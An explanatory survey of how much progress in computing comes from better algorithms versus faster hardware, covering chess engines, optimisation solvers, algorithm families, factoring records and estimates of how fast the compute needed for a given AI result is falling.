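According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a major rating list included a program from 1997 but had tested it only on an old Pentium, so someone still had to run it on new hardware. The post also found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. Over the same period, the speed of a good PC processor rose by a factor of 8.

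The 32-fold gain from software is five doublings and the 8-fold gain from compute is three, so software supplied five of the eight doublings, or 63%. The post measures the gain in rating points instead, and attributes 50 to 70% of it to software and the rest to compute.

Players still argue about what counts as software progress, because a better program may need more memory than an old computer had. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, one poster ridiculed the strictest rule, which counts only programs that fit into the 64 kilobytes of an old chess computer. By that logic, the poster wrote, there has been no progress since Alan Turing in 1948, because programmers in the 1980s also had better hardware than he did. The same poster claimed that a 2020 version of Stockfish easily beat the 2005 program Fruit on the same machine with a thousandth of Fruit's thinking time.

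### Programs that plan production

The longest records come from linear programming. It can be used to find, for example, how much of each product a factory should make to keep costs as low as possible without running out of materials or machine time. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the answers to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. Companies have sold software for these problems for decades, and old versions still exist.

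The most famous comparison appears in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report to the US president by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). In a passage quoted in *Big Problems with Big Iron* (2011), the mathematician Martin Grötschel describes a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of 43 million. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011).

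Grötschel's starting figure of 82 years is almost certainly an estimate extrapolated from a shorter test. Robert Bixby, who helped create two of the leading solvers, describes what looks like that test in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). He lists the times that three versions of the solver CPLEX took on a planning model with about 1.6 million variables, all on a single 2 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59 seconds, which is about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for a slower 1988 computer, gives 82 years.

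One model is weak evidence about linear programming in general, and Grace thinks it very likely that somebody chose this one because it showed a large speedup (*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, 2013). A broader study by Bixby (2002) found that machines and algorithms had each become about 1,000 times faster. Together, these gains are a speedup of about a million, so a problem that once took a year to solve would take about 30 seconds.

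Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the best solvers of about 2001 and of 2020 on the same modern PC, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. To measure the hardware gain, they also ran an old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and found that the new PC was about 20 times as fast. Better software solved linear programs 9 times as fast and mixed-integer programs 50 times as fast. Over twenty years, the 50-fold gain comes to about 22% a year.

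The averages cover only the problems that the old software could finish within 24 hours. Of 240 problems in a standard collection of mixed-integer programs, the old solvers failed on 149 even on the modern PC. The new ones solved those in 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues refused to turn this into a single speedup, because the result depends on how the researcher scores a failure. Counting each failure as a one-hour run gives a factor of 37. A 24-hour limit gives 335, and heavier penalties give more than 8,000.

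A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. If the answer is 3.5 trucks, it splits the problem into one version with at most 3 trucks and another with at least 4, and repeats this until it has ruled out everything except the best whole-number answer. Difficult problems can split into hundreds of thousands of versions. A better algorithm can reduce the number of versions the solver has to work through, while a faster machine only gets through them sooner.

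On one problem, an old solver on the Pentium III worked through 28,354 versions of the problem in about 32 hours. A new solver on the modern PC needed only one version and finished in 2.7 seconds, which is 43,725 times faster. On another problem, the same change of solver and computer gave a speedup of only 33. Since the hardware accounts for a factor of about 20 in both speedups, the software contributed a factor of about 2,000 to the first and very little to the second.

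More computing time helped the old solvers surprisingly little. Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that these solvers took between 2 and 24 hours to solve, so on a machine twelve times faster they would have solved few more problems within a two-hour limit.

The same study found little progress in the theory of linear programming. The gains came mostly from better use of memory and sparse data, better simplification before the main calculation, and a choice of several methods. This fits Bixby's account of starting out in the early 1980s, when he knew a great deal of theory but not that the textbook way of arranging the calculation was numerically unstable.

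The table collects the measurements that separate software from hardware. The last column counts doublings, as in the chess example.

| Problem | Years | Gain from software | Gain from hardware | Software's share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 | 61% |
| Linear programs, Bixby | about 1987–2001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Linear programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 42% |
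| Mixed-integer programs, Bixby | 1991–2017 | 1.3 million | about 4,300 | 63% |
| Mixed-integer programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 57% |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2021 | 32 | 8 | 63% |

Software accounted for between two fifths and two thirds of the doublings in every row. The hardware figure for mixed-integer programs from 1991 is based on Bixby's remark that modern software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a modern machine. Dividing the software speedup of 1.3 million by 300 gives 4,300.

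The figure of 1.3 million is the least certain in the table. Bixby multiplied the gains between successive versions of two solvers, and the gains up to 2007 multiply to 29,530. Lodi compared the first and last of those CPLEX versions directly and, according to Koch and colleagues, found an average gain of only 68, apparently on nearly the same set of problems. The direct comparison probably understates the gain, because the 1991 version failed to finish 85% of the problems within the time limit and nobody knows how long it would have needed. If the factor really was 68, the total gain from software would be about 2,900 and software's share of the doublings would fall to 49%.

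Solver companies also have a reason to report large gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Gurobi's chief executive designed one of the main benchmarks and carried out the analysis, although the benchmark's time limit made the early solvers look better than they were. Mittelmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, describes a worse case. At a 2018 conference, Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX, using only 99 problems from a set of 240 that made sense as a benchmark only when used in full. Gurobi apologised on the last day of the conference. The owners of CPLEX and a third solver, Xpress, then asked Mittelmann to remove their results from all his benchmarks.

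Hardware and software are also hard to separate when a new machine needs a new method. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics chips (GPUs) in 2020. By March 2026, Mittelmann was comparing several that did in an updated version of the same talk. For linear programs, the GPU version of the COPT solver took an average of 21 seconds on an Nvidia H100 and 15 on the newer B200, while the ordinary version took 25 on an Intel processor.

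### More than a hundred kinds of algorithm

Chess programs and commercial solvers are a poor sample of computing, because people tend to measure progress where there has been a lot of it. Grace's survey covered six areas: SAT, games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (which includes planning problems) and machine learning. Where the evidence allowed a comparison, algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware.

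Grace warned that such estimates are probably optimistic. In SAT competitions, where the organisers fixed the rules in advance, solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year. Surveys that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress. Grace cites a report in which better algorithms sped up simulations of simple magnetic materials by a factor of 10 million between 1970 and 1995, while better hardware sped them up by only 1,000, but the report was written to win support for large simulations. AI Impacts (2017) repeats the 50 to 100% estimate "with low confidence".

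Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias by starting from 57 textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They then used more than 1,100 research papers to work out how the number of steps had fallen since the first algorithm in each family, and compared the result with the growth in processor speed from 1978 to 2017.

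| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% a year |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% a year |

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. Some of these algorithms may already be the best possible, and others may have received little attention. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. For most families in that group, the number of steps the first algorithm needed grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and no realistic increase in hardware speed could have made up for that.

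The gain from a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem, because a better algorithm usually changes how fast the work grows. Suppose a program must find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the best run is 4, −1, 2, with a sum of 5. The obvious method adds up every run separately and takes about n³ steps for n numbers. A method from 1982 goes through the list once. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and stores the highest total so far.

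The 1982 method takes about a million times fewer steps for a thousand numbers, and about a trillion times fewer for a million numbers. Computing Community Consortium (2024) quotes a researcher, Lynch, who compares this trillion-fold reduction with a 30,000-fold gain from hardware over 30 years.

The factor of a trillion depends heavily on the starting point, just as the matrix experiment's factor of 53,292 depends on starting with plain Python. The n³ method was only the first attempt, and Ulf Grenander, who proposed the problem in 1977, soon cut the work to n² steps himself. All the progress in how the number of steps grows with n came within about five years, and there has been none since 1982, while hardware has kept improving.

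Sherry and Thompson's measure also leaves out constant factors, but including them made almost no difference for the 65% of algorithm families where they could count the actual steps. Their survey excludes approximate methods, the use of more cores, and algorithms that only save memory, so it misses many of the gains that matter to a programmer.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises studies like these as showing that algorithmic progress often doubles the effective compute for a task every one to two years, although some areas stagnate. Bixby's 1.8-fold yearly gain for mixed-integer programs fits that range. Koch and colleagues' results imply slower progress, with a doubling every three and a half years for mixed-integer programs and every six for linear ones. Sherry and Thompson's median algorithm family is also slower, taking about five years to double at a million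 items.

Hardware's contribution also depends on spending, because people buy more machines as well as faster ones. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It found that designers got better results by increasing their computing power faster than hardware improved, at considerable expense.

In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that hardware and algorithms may often improve at similar rates because programmers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need fast computers to try them out. If so, some of the progress attributed to software in the swap experiments is due to hardware, because programmers developed the 2019 solvers on faster computers than a 1999 PC. Hanson points out that this can be tested, since single processors have nearly stopped getting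 faster while parallel machines have not. If the idea is right, parallel algorithms should keep improving as before, and other algorithms should improve more slowly.

### Factoring records

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest such number anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition then reached 862 bits with the company's AI agent Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic later reached 896 bits with Claude.

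Both records came from a better implementation and the hardware it could use, not from a new algorithm. The AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, then ran it on machines that would otherwise have stood idle. The two contributions are hard to separate, because the software could not use those GPUs until it was rewritten.

The number field sieve is the best method known for numbers of this size. By the standard formula for its running time, which ignores smaller terms, an 896-bit number takes about 6.7 times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs in their data centres.

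The jump looks smaller beside the older records. The record rose from 250 to 270 decimal digits in about six and a half years, or about 3 digits a year. AI Impacts found an average of about 4.5 digits a year over roughly half a century, and Grace's figure, for a shorter period, is 5.5. The two records of September 2026 therefore only partly made up for a slow stretch.

More compute also explains much of the earlier growth. Grace found that the processor time behind each record had increased about 10,000-fold since 1990, after a rough adjustment for processor speed. Better algorithms helped too, but nobody held compute fixed between records, so the records cannot show by how much.

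### An algorithm that saves almost nothing

An algorithm that is faster in theory does not always reduce the hardware a task needs. Sherry and Thompson mention a family of matrix multiplication methods, beginning with one from 1990, that has no working implementations as far as they know, because the constant factors are so large. By contrast, tuning sped up the MIT matrix program without changing its operation count.

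Alman and Vassilevska Williams's 3SUM algorithm is an extreme example. For a billion numbers, it saves less than 2% of the steps, even before counting constant factors. The number of steps falls by a factor of n^0.0008, so halving it would require a list of 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Koch and colleagues measured a 20-fold hardware gain over two decades, or about 16% a year. At that rate, hardware progress produces a 1.7% saving in about six weeks.

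## How fast is the compute needed for a given AI result falling?

In recent years, the compute needed for a fixed AI result has probably fallen several-fold annually, much faster than processors have improved. Published estimates range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because researchers hold different results fixed and disagree about which improvements count as better algorithms.

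Training is the long calculation that creates an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until it handles a large set of examples well. Inference is the much shorter calculation the finished model does each time someone uses it. Most of the estimates are for training.

Researchers measure progress by choosing a result, such as a test score, and finding the least training compute that any model had used to reach it by each date. They then fit a trend to those figures. Each figure is an upper bound on the compute the result requires, so the trend describes how fast that bound is falling.

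If the least compute needed to reach a certain score falls from 10^24 FLOP one January to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP the next, that is a 4-fold fall in a year, or one halving every 6 months. A 3-fold yearly fall is 1.58 halvings, so the halving time is 12 ÷ 1.58, or 7.6 months. A 10-fold yearly fall gives a halving time of 3.6 months. Over three years, a 3-fold yearly fall compounds to 27-fold, and a 10-fold yearly fall to 1,000-fold.

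### Early estimates

The first well-known estimate came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown counted how much arithmetic it took to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The networks all learned from the same labelled pictures, so better data cannot explain the gain.

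*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) made a similar estimate for models that predict text, with prediction loss as the fixed result. The loss is calculated from the probability the model gave, at each position in a text, to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69.

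For language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 3-fold a year. The uncertainty is large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by an author of the 2024 paper, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64-fold a year after an update to the data. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

### A race to train one small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer project, comes closer to a controlled measurement. Participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on standardised hardware. Between May 2024 and the spring of 2026, the time fell from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The 82 recorded improvements together produced a 33-fold speedup, or nearly 6-fold a year. That rate comes from one small model and a starting program that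 nobody had yet tuned for speed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. A 33-fold gain equals about 350 successive 1% speedups, so at that rate it took about 5,600 hours. METR calls its estimate very uncertain.

It also let six AI models work on the already highly tuned program, with a budget of up to $10,000 a run. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were random noise.

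### One scale for many benchmarks

People usually care more about what a model can do than about how well it predicts text. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure ability more directly. But models improve so quickly that most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which is too short to fit a trend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. Their formula predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal, and the predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability exceeds difficulty. They then used a computer to find the numbers that best fit the real scores. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

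A single number can't describe all of a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

To separate algorithms from compute, Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k describes how much extra compute helps and b describes the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each generation come in several sizes but share their algorithms and data, so the differences between them should be due to compute. The average value of k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to capability.

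Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability was falling about 6-fold a year.

That figure depends heavily on k. If compute helps less than Ho and colleagues assumed, algorithms must have contributed more to the observed progress. The second LLaMA generation's k of 0.20 gives a rate of 4-fold a year, while LLaMA 3.1's 0.12 gives 20-fold. They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. They put the overall range at 1 to 50-fold. When they tracked the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9-fold.

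The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better algorithms and data accounted for a little over half of the improvement, similar to software's share of the doublings in chess programs and commercial solvers.

### Catching up with a known result

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The post estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after some model has first reached it.

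It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. For each level of the index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, which gives a separate rate of decline for each level.

The headline figure is an average of those rates, weighted by the author's judgement. It is almost 60-fold a year (1.76 powers of ten), which means the compute needed halves every 2 months. Their median is only 16-fold a year. For the following year, the author expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

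The main weakness is that each line is fitted to only a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points falls 5-fold a month, or about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year. That rate is implausible, and the gap between the two models may not reflect better software at all. Taking a median limits the effect of such outliers, which can pull up an average.

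Matching an existing model is also easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can save a lot of compute by training its model on the existing one's answers. This method cannot help build the first model at a new level, because there are no better answers to learn from. A 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to catch up is therefore compatible with much slower progress at the frontier.

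A simpler comparison gives a lower rate. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Epoch AI uses the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores to estimate a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. The author's overall guess, which includes the later stages of training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

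### Falling prices

Price is another measure of efficiency, and it reflects the cost of using a model rather than training it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices companies charged for access to AI models between April 2024 and late 2025, and calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark.

They priced the whole test because the price per token can mislead. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and writes 1,000 tokens to answer a question, while a newer one costs $2 per million but reasons at length and writes 10,000. The newer model costs one-fifth as much per token but twice as much per answer.

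Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For a given score, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on a mathematics test. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, they had only 21 prices, too few to rule out no progress.

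Prices can fall because of better algorithms, cheaper chips or smaller profit margins. To isolate algorithms, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they attributed a roughly 3-fold price drop per year to better algorithms.

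Gundlach and colleagues found that testing a typical new model on these benchmarks cost at least as much as before, because developers used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Result held fixed | Years | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
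| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction loss | 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 8 months |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Prediction loss of a small model | 2024–2026 | 6-fold | 5 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across 38 benchmarks | to 2025 | 6-fold | 5 months |
| MIRI, median | Score on a benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Score on a benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 2 months |
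| Gundlach and colleagues, price | Benchmark score | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10-fold | 4 to 5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms | Benchmark score | 2024–2025 | 3-fold | 8 months |

Four of these estimates of language-model progress are near 3-fold or 6-fold a year, but the agreement may be a coincidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) compares the 2024 estimate with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate and a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Byrnes argues that the three figures describe different things and that the two about training are misleading, but has no experience training language models and asked for corrections from people who do.

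Some of the gains attributed to algorithms came from better data. At 10-fold a year, the compute needed would have fallen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 (2019) and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models work in broadly similar ways. Drawing on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, Epoch AI finds it more plausible that much of the gain came from data. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but they now filter the text heavily, pay experts to write examples and add text written by other models. Much of this material resembles the benchmark tasks. Better training data reduces the compute needed for a given score even if the algorithm stays the same.

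Training on another model's output, known as distillation, makes the figures harder to interpret. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT with 3% of the training compute. That 33-fold gain leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. Together, the two took 103% of BERT's compute. Researchers usually count only the final training run, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, though they could do so only where developers had disclosed the practice. Byrnes thinks distillation is also the main reason prices have fallen, since small, cheap models improve whenever the large models they are trained on do.

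Developers can also tune a model to the benchmarks, and some test questions may leak into its training data. Its score then rises faster than its usefulness, so the compute needed for a given score falls faster than the compute needed for real work. Epoch AI suspects this effect is real but modest, because much of the models' improvement carries over to other tasks.

The statistics can also mislead because training compute and algorithmic quality have both grown steadily, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused an improvement. One of the Epoch AI author's earlier papers also used a formula that assumed every company had equally good algorithms at any given time. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the formula attributes part of their advantage to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less compute, it overestimates that progress.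 Parker Whitfill, who has made his own estimate, argued that the true rate might be as much as 9 times slower. The Epoch AI author calls this objection potentially devastating.

Finally, measures based on time or money, such as the NanoGPT times and prices, include gains from better implementation, but FLOP counts do not. Tuning sped up Chen's matrix program without changing its FLOP, so a FLOP count would show no progress. Byrnes accepts that these gains can be large, perhaps 20-fold for a program that starts out badly written, but points out that they are limited because a chip cannot exceed its peak rate.

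These gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company trains at 60% of its chips' peak rate. It buys many more chips, which spend more time waiting for one another, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then raise it back to 60%. This makes the program 1.5 times faster, but anyone who adds that gain to the growth in the company's computing power counts the same improvement twice.

Byrnes estimates that the core learning method has improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. The gains from those two changes grow with the size of the training run, which Byrnes thinks explains most of the 3-fold rate in the 2024 estimate.

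As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73 seven years later, a fall of nearly 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better implementation for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors are guesses, chosen to show that slow algorithmic progress is consistent with the 600-fold fall. The three factors other than hardware multiply to 100, or about 1.9-fold a year.

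Most of these estimates also leave out much of the progress in post-training, when developers teach a model that has already learned to predict text to follow instructions and reason through problems. Few companies disclose how much compute they use for this stage. Epoch AI cites a rough estimate that the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks by the same amount as using 10 times more compute.

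### OpenAI's record of prediction loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the prediction loss of the models the company has trained since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The loss is measured after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The test data comes from OpenAI's own code, which it kept out of the training data.

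GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, which corresponds to 40%. OpenAI's newest models have losses below 0.8, and one with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

The improvement came mostly in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard formulas for how loss depends on compute, the decline should have slowed, because each further increase in compute brings a smaller gain.

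The faster fall could come from better methods, much larger training runs or both. Measuring efficiency requires both the result and the compute that produced it, and OpenAI published only the result, so the chart doesn't show that algorithms have improved seven times as fast. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI automating some of the work.

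In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the bend in the curve. gw argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. By then the company also had far more computing power, so it could quickly train several larger models. This would make the bend a one-time catch-up from a kind of hardware overhang. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but criticises METR for not treating it as the default explanation.

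The slow stretch before 2026 is also doubtful evidence about how much algorithms improved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If GPT-5.2 took much less compute to pretrain than GPT-4, efficiency could have improved a great deal while the loss stayed nearly flat.

Part of the curve's shape may also be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have raised the loss of later models and hidden some of their progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. The choice of test data also matters, because a company could lower its loss on code by training on more code, without improving the model at anything else.

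The loss also leaves out post-training. Learning to reason step by step greatly improves what a model can do but does not reduce the loss. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* about reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in December 2026, and it also falls over time.

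Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that progress on broader indexes of capability did not speed up in the same way. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A model that predicts each token better may therefore gain less than expected on a test that allows long reasoning.

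The same reduction in loss can also bring different gains in ability at different points on the curve. Loss cannot reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest loss possible. OpenAI expects that as its models approach that limit, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in ability.

The published figures include pairs of models that could be used to measure efficiency. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. He also quotes Microsoft's report that its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If the companies disclosed the training compute for each model, dividing one figure in a pair by the other would give the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the less efficient recipe needs to reach the same loss.

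## Do AI efficiency gains hold on small computers?

Most improvements in AI training help small and large runs by about the same modest factor. The largest gains came from two changes that help more as the run gets bigger, so they help much less with training on a small computer. Small computers do better at running finished models, because a developer has already done most of the computation on a large computer.

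### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one as a function of compute, though researchers often quote it as a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach some result, the new method needs C ÷ f(C), where f(C) is the gain at that scale.

Suppose an old method halves its error each time it gets 16 times as much compute. One new method always needs a third as much compute as the old one to reach the same error. Another new method halves its error each time compute increases fourfold, but is no better than the old method at the smallest scale.

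| Target error | Compute, old method | Compute, method that always needs a third | Compute, method whose error falls faster | Gain from the faster-falling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 256 | 85 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 1,365 | 64 | 64 |

In general, if the old method's error is proportional to 1/C^a and the new one's to 1/C^b, the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). Here a is 1/4 and b is 1/2, so the gain is the square root of the old method's compute. A researcher with only enough compute for the first row would discard the method whose gain reaches 64 in the last row.

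### Small gains at small scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell nearly 3-fold a year, which compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer that had 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

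No single component gave a gain of 2-fold or more. The newer method of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and the newer activation function, which controls how strongly each unit in the network responds, gave a 1.17-fold gain. AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain over SGD, an older rule. Changing how the size of those adjustments varies during training made less than a 5% difference.

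Multiplying these gains together overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes made since 2017 at once, the product of the individual gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. For all the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Using results from individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the measured figures to 2.7 and 5.9, which are still below the products. The researchers compare the effect to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts do not suit the engine, so the experiment would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

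Some changes were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took estimates from other studies. Better data might multiply the gain by 3, better ways of splitting text into tokens by 1.6, and mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few parts of the network process each token, by 2. These estimates bring the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Transformers against LSTMs

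An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares each token directly with the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same web text, in many sizes from about 1.6 million to 20 or 30 million parameters, to find out whether the Transformer's advantage changes with scale.

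The researchers estimated the lowest possible loss for their data, 1.9, and fitted a curve to the rest:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these values, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's excess loss and 14% of the LSTM's. Halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the Transformer and 31,000 times as much for the LSTM, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows by a factor of about 18 with each halving.

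The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, 2.5. At the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, the fitted curves give a gain of about 77-fold.

The other changes had little effect on the exponent. A Transformer without the four newer components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's, and the choice between AdamW and SGD made little difference. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech recognition study that also found a steeper curve for Transformers, but several other studies found that the exponent hardly changes between designs.

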